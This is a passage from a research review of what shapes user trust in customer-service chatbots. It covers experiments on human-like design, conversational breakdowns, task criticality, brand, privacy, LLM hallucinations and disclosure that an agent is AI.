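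Comparing these results requires some caution because the researchers did not all measure the same thing. Lyzen and his co-authors measured an intention to trust, for example, while the Norwegian scale included statements about deception and suspicion. Bouyzourn and Birch cite a 2025 review that found inconsistent definitions and measures across research on trust in AI chatbots.

Brand is the least tested factor. None of these surveys measured what people thought of the company behind the chatbot, although later researchers sometimes treat its effect on trust as settled. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) says earlier research demonstrated that trust in a company influences trust in its chatbot, but this overstates the evidence, which is the written answers of 25 people. The paper does propose a proper test, by asking whether trust in a university carries over to the university's own LLM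 chatbot.

Later work has also overstated the finding on human-likeness. *Supporting mental health self-care discovery through a chatbot*, a 2023 article, states that the majority of participants in the 2018 study preferred human-like chatbots for building trust. In fact, six of the thirteen participants did, and three were against human-likeness.

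## What happens to trust when the factors are varied in experiments?

The interviews and surveys can show which factors are associated with trust, but not which ones cause it. Experiments can test for causes by changing the chatbot itself. If researchers randomly decide which users get a chatbot with a human name, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in trust very probably comes from the name.

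### Human-likeness and breakdowns

For *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (2022), Law, Følstad and van As built a chatbot for an invented bank, Boost Bank. They asked 251 people to use it for three tasks: finding out about loan interest rates, asking how to apply for a loan and booking an appointment with an adviser. Half the versions had a human picture, the name Robin and a chatty style ("I am happy to help you"). The others had an abstract icon and an impersonal style.

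The versions also differed in how they handled the loan application. Some understood the request at once. Others failed to understand it, asked the person to reword it and then answered (a repaired breakdown). The rest failed twice and said they could not help. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, three statements about whether they could depend on, rely on and count on the chatbot for customer service. The table shows the average for each version.

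| Version | No breakdown | Repaired breakdown | Unrepaired breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 5.32 | 4.84 | 3.46 |
| Not human-like | 4.72 | 4.59 | 3.29 |

When everything went smoothly, users trusted the human-like chatbot, which had a name and a friendly manner, 0.60 points more than the plain one. After a breakdown that wasn't repaired, trust was 1.86 points lower for the human-like chatbot and 1.43 points lower for the plain one. Users therefore trusted a human-like chatbot that failed much less than a plain one that worked. Across all the versions, human-likeness accounted for roughly 1.8% of the variation in general trust, and the chatbot's performance for roughly 23%.

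The trust gap between the friendly and the plain chatbot was narrower after a breakdown, at 0.17 points when the breakdown went unrepaired. It would have been wider if human-likeness protected trust. The narrowing may be chance, since the test for an interaction was far from significant (p = .65). De Visser's 2016 study had found a protective effect. Law and colleagues suggest that their participants had little reason to care about the chatbot's manner in short text conversations with an unknown bank.

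Their discussion slightly understates the effect of human-likeness. It reports a significant advantage only for the first task, where trust averaged 5.73 for the human-like versions and 5.24 for the others, but their analysis also found a small significant effect on general trust (p = .033). There is reason to be cautious about this second effect, because the group with the human-like, faultless chatbot also reported the most satisfaction with customer-service chatbots in general, at 5.07, while the other five groups ranged from 4.06 to 4.39. Chance may have put more chatbot enthusiasts in that group, which would inflate its general trust score of 5.32. Or a pleasant conversation may have improved their opinion of chatbots, since they answered the satisfaction question afterwards.

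People's trust in this chatbot did correlate with their attitude to chatbots in general. Law, van As and Følstad re-analysed data from the same 251 participants in *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*. They found that the people most inclined to use chatbots gave an average trust rating of 5.13, compared with 3.71 for those least inclined. Gender and age made no significant difference. The link with attitude resembles the 2019 finding on propensity to trust technology. Both are correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign people an attitude.

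Averaged over both designs, general trust was about 5.0 without a breakdown, 4.7 after a repaired one and 3.4 after an unrepaired one. The difference between the first two was not significant, so having to ask twice seems to harm trust much less than getting no help. However, the repair always worked at the second attempt, whereas a real customer may reword a question three times or give up after one try. The chatbot also detected its failures to understand. When a chatbot matches a message to the wrong intent with high confidence, only the customer can notice the error. Law and colleagues cite a small series of case reports in which chatbots gave such false positives in response to between 14% and 28% of messages.

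### Early failures, late failures and what is at stake

In an experiment published in 2024, the same three researchers varied when the breakdown came and how critical the tasks were. To choose the tasks, Følstad and colleagues had 63 people rate 60 banking tasks for complexity, risk and the need for personal treatment. The three high-criticality tasks were reporting a card swallowed by a cash machine, asking about an unknown transaction and insuring a car for use abroad. The low-criticality tasks were asking about loan rates, scheduling automatic payments and asking what it costs to change bank.

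Each of 257 British participants did either the three high-criticality tasks or the three low-criticality ones. The chatbot either failed in one task (the first, second or third), without repair, or did not fail at all. At the end, participants rated their overall trust on the same kind of scale as before.

| Tasks | No breakdown | Breakdown in first task | In second task | In third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
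| High criticality | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Low criticality | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Trust fell by 1.8 points for high-criticality tasks and 1.6 for low-criticality tasks when the chatbot failed the last task, about twice as much as when it failed the first. Participants may have remembered the last failure better because it was more recent when they filled in the questionnaire. An early failure may also have mattered less because the chatbot had two more chances to do better. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the early failures were both older and followed by more successes.

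If time alone restores trust, a company can wait, but if people need to see the chatbot succeed, the company has to persuade them to try again. Participants had to finish all three tasks, while a real customer might close the chat after a breakdown and never use the chatbot again.

Trust in the chatbot's help with a particular task recovered much more completely. Participants whose first high-criticality task failed rated their trust for that task at 1.10, and for the next task, which succeeded, at 6.14. With low-criticality tasks, the figures were 1.04 and 5.78. The low scores are unsurprising, since the chatbot hadn't helped with those tasks. The 6.14 rating was for the task about the swallowed card. Groups that did this task first, before anything had gone wrong, rated their trust between 5.83 and 5.90, so the earlier failure had evidently not reduced trust in the chatbot's help with the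 card.

This is not quite the same as forgiving the chatbot, because the questionnaire after the second task asked about the card, not about the unknown transaction where the chatbot had failed. Overall trust also stayed 0.8 points below that of the group without a breakdown, even after two successes. Participants seem to have concluded, correctly, that the chatbot was good at some things and bad at others.

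Task criticality made no significant difference to overall trust at the end (p = .21), and a breakdown harmed trust about equally in both kinds of task. Yet before they used the chatbot, participants said that the high-criticality tasks required more trust and that they were less likely to use a chatbot for them. Perceived risk may therefore matter more when people decide whether to use a chatbot than when they judge it afterwards. This fits Mayer and colleagues' model, in which risk affects whether a person acts on trust. It also suggests another explanation for the link between risk and trust in the 2019 questionnaire. Those respondents had already used the chatbot, and a bad answer may have made some of them feel less safe.

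The experiment was a weak test of risk, though, because participants could not refuse the task and had not really lost any money. One described feeling "slightly frustrated but relieved it's only an experiment". The type of task may also matter, even when the chatbot works. In the high-criticality group without a breakdown, trust fell from 5.90 for the swallowed card to 4.46 for the unknown transaction, then rose to 5.58 for the car insurance. Følstad and colleagues think the nature of the transaction task may explain the drop. The chatbot's answer could also explain it, because if money had left the account, the chatbot could only promise that staff would get in touch.

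In both experiments, paid participants recruited through Prolific carried out made-up tasks with an intent-based chatbot. Both experiments measured trust within a single short session, so they can't show whether a breakdown still matters a month later. One of the three researchers, Nena van As, worked for boost.ai, which supplied the chatbot platform. The finding that breakdowns badly damage trust doesn't make chatbots look good, but boost.ai sells chatbots and could benefit from the advice to invest in better ones.

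In the second experiment, the team also discarded 77 of 334 responses because of missing tasks. If frustrated people had dropped out more often, the breakdown groups would look too trusting. However, the eight remaining groups had 30 to 36 members each, so a large bias of this kind is unlikely.

### Other experiments on human-likeness, brand and privacy

Experiments that measure satisfaction have found more benefit from human-likeness. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, in *Artificial Normality*, argue that people expect humans to make small mistakes, so a minor error seems more normal when a chatbot appears human. Their two experiments generally supported this, as errors affected satisfaction less when participants perceived the chatbot as more human. Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024), in *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, ran two experiments with 252 participants and concluded that humanness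 affects satisfaction through users' feelings.

These results are compatible with those from Boost Bank, because satisfaction is not the same as trust. How humanness is measured may also matter, because how human a chatbot seems depends partly on whether it works. At Boost Bank, participants rated the human-like version 4.35 out of 7 for human-likeness when it worked and 2.92 after an unrepaired breakdown. Researchers who rely on such ratings may attribute users' satisfaction to the chatbot's humanness when it seemed human because it had helped them.

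A chatbot's failure can also affect how customers see the company. Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, showed 286 business students images of a failed attempt to book a restaurant table and asked how strongly they would avoid the restaurant. On a seven-point scale, avoidance averaged 5.31 when a human had failed, 5.62 for a human-like chatbot and 5.95 for a machine-like one. When the booking was for an important anniversary dinner, the averages were 5.04, 5.61 and 6.02. For an ordinary dinner, the averages did not differ significantly. Two further experiments, one about doctors' appointments, tested the chatbot's tone. A human-like chatbot provoked less avoidance when it chatted sociably than when it kept to the task.

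In Kuanr and colleagues' first experiment, avoidance of the restaurant with the human-like chatbot was practically the same for important and ordinary bookings (5.61 and 5.63). This doesn't fit their conclusion that a critical service makes avoidance worse. The gap between the chatbot and the human agent was wider for important bookings mainly because students were more lenient when a human failed at an important booking (5.04) than at an ordinary one (5.54). Every student saw a failure, so the experiment can't show how much damage a chatbot's failure does to a brand compared with a successful booking.

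These experiments also do not test the brand factor from the 2018 study. Boost Bank and the restaurant were both fictitious, so participants had no existing view of either company. That was sensible for studying failures, but a direct test of brand would put the same chatbot on the websites of a well-regarded bank and a badly regarded one.

For *In 'Private, Secure & Conversational' FinBots We Trust* (2021), Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues had 410 British participants read about a bank's chatbot, either the friendly and empathetic Emma or the more technical XRO23, and list what helped them trust it. Privacy and security came first for both chatbots, and Ng and colleagues concluded that in finance these matter more than conversational ability.

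But both descriptions presented the chatbot as secure and private and the bank as reputable. Only the human-like features varied, so the experiment did not test whether better privacy would raise trust. Some participants may also have listed privacy because they had just read about it. Law and colleagues asked Boost Bank's users what mattered most for trust and counted only 13 mentions of privacy, compared with 147 mentions of information qualities such as clarity and accuracy. Those users had little reason to worry about privacy, though, since nobody had asked them for sensitive information.

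### When a wrong answer sounds right

Boost Bank's chatbot replied that it could not help, so users knew it had failed. An LLM chatbot's invented answers can be harder to spot, and a customer who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to trust the chatbot less. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of LLM errors outside customer service, found that people became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

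People's own accounts fit this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust in LLMs, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations and probably lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This person now had a reason to doubt the earlier answers, although their accuracy had not changed.

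Experiments on customer service have begun to include hallucinations. In an online experiment, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025, *Can you imagine?*) found that hallucinations reduced satisfaction less when users perceived the chatbot as more human, and they recommend that companies give LLM chatbots a human-like design. The recommendation makes sense for a company that wants satisfied customers, but a milder reaction may not help a customer who has just received false information, especially if it means they don't check the next answer.

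*LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* (2025) surveyed 274 potential users and measured reactions more directly related to trust. All the types of hallucination it covered could undermine trust, and people were most concerned about false information that could have bad consequences for them. Researchers from boost.ai helped write this study too, according to the company's article *Orchestrating trust*. The survey can show how seriously people take hallucinations, but not how many they would miss in a real conversation.

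*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared people's reactions to different apologies from LLM chatbots for their errors. Comments expressing distrust were about twice as common for hallucinations (17.5%) as for other factual errors (9.2%). In another 20.1% of the comments on hallucinations, people said their trust would depend on how the chatbot performed in future, much as Boost Bank's users judged each new task by its result.

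Studies of disclosure appear to contradict each other because they test different kinds of disclosure. De Kock's (2025) master's thesis, *The Impact of GenAI-Disclosure on the Evaluation of Chatbot Conversations*, compared a customer-service chatbot that introduced itself as based on ChatGPT with one that called itself only a chatbot. The disclosure affected neither trust nor perceived expertise. Trust rose after a successful conversation and fell after an error. The errors were misunderstandings, which users can notice. De Kock left out hallucinations because people can hardly detect them without already knowing the right answer.

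Other experiments have found that disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust or sales. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. In a 2019 sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, revealing that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by more than 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), though customers may refuse to buy for reasons other than distrust.

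De Kock's participants all knew they were using a chatbot and learned only what kind it was. Learning that you are talking to an AI at all is probably a bigger surprise. The stakes may also matter. Følstad and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Mozafari and others in which disclosing that the agent was a chatbot harmed trust more when the service was critical.

Companies might reduce the harm by explaining why they use AI. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field experiment to test this with an LLM chatbot that arranges appointments for a large technology company. The experiment randomly assigns calls to different introductions and measures how customers respond. These customers have real appointments to make, whereas most of the people who asked Boost Bank how to apply for a loan presumably didn't want one.
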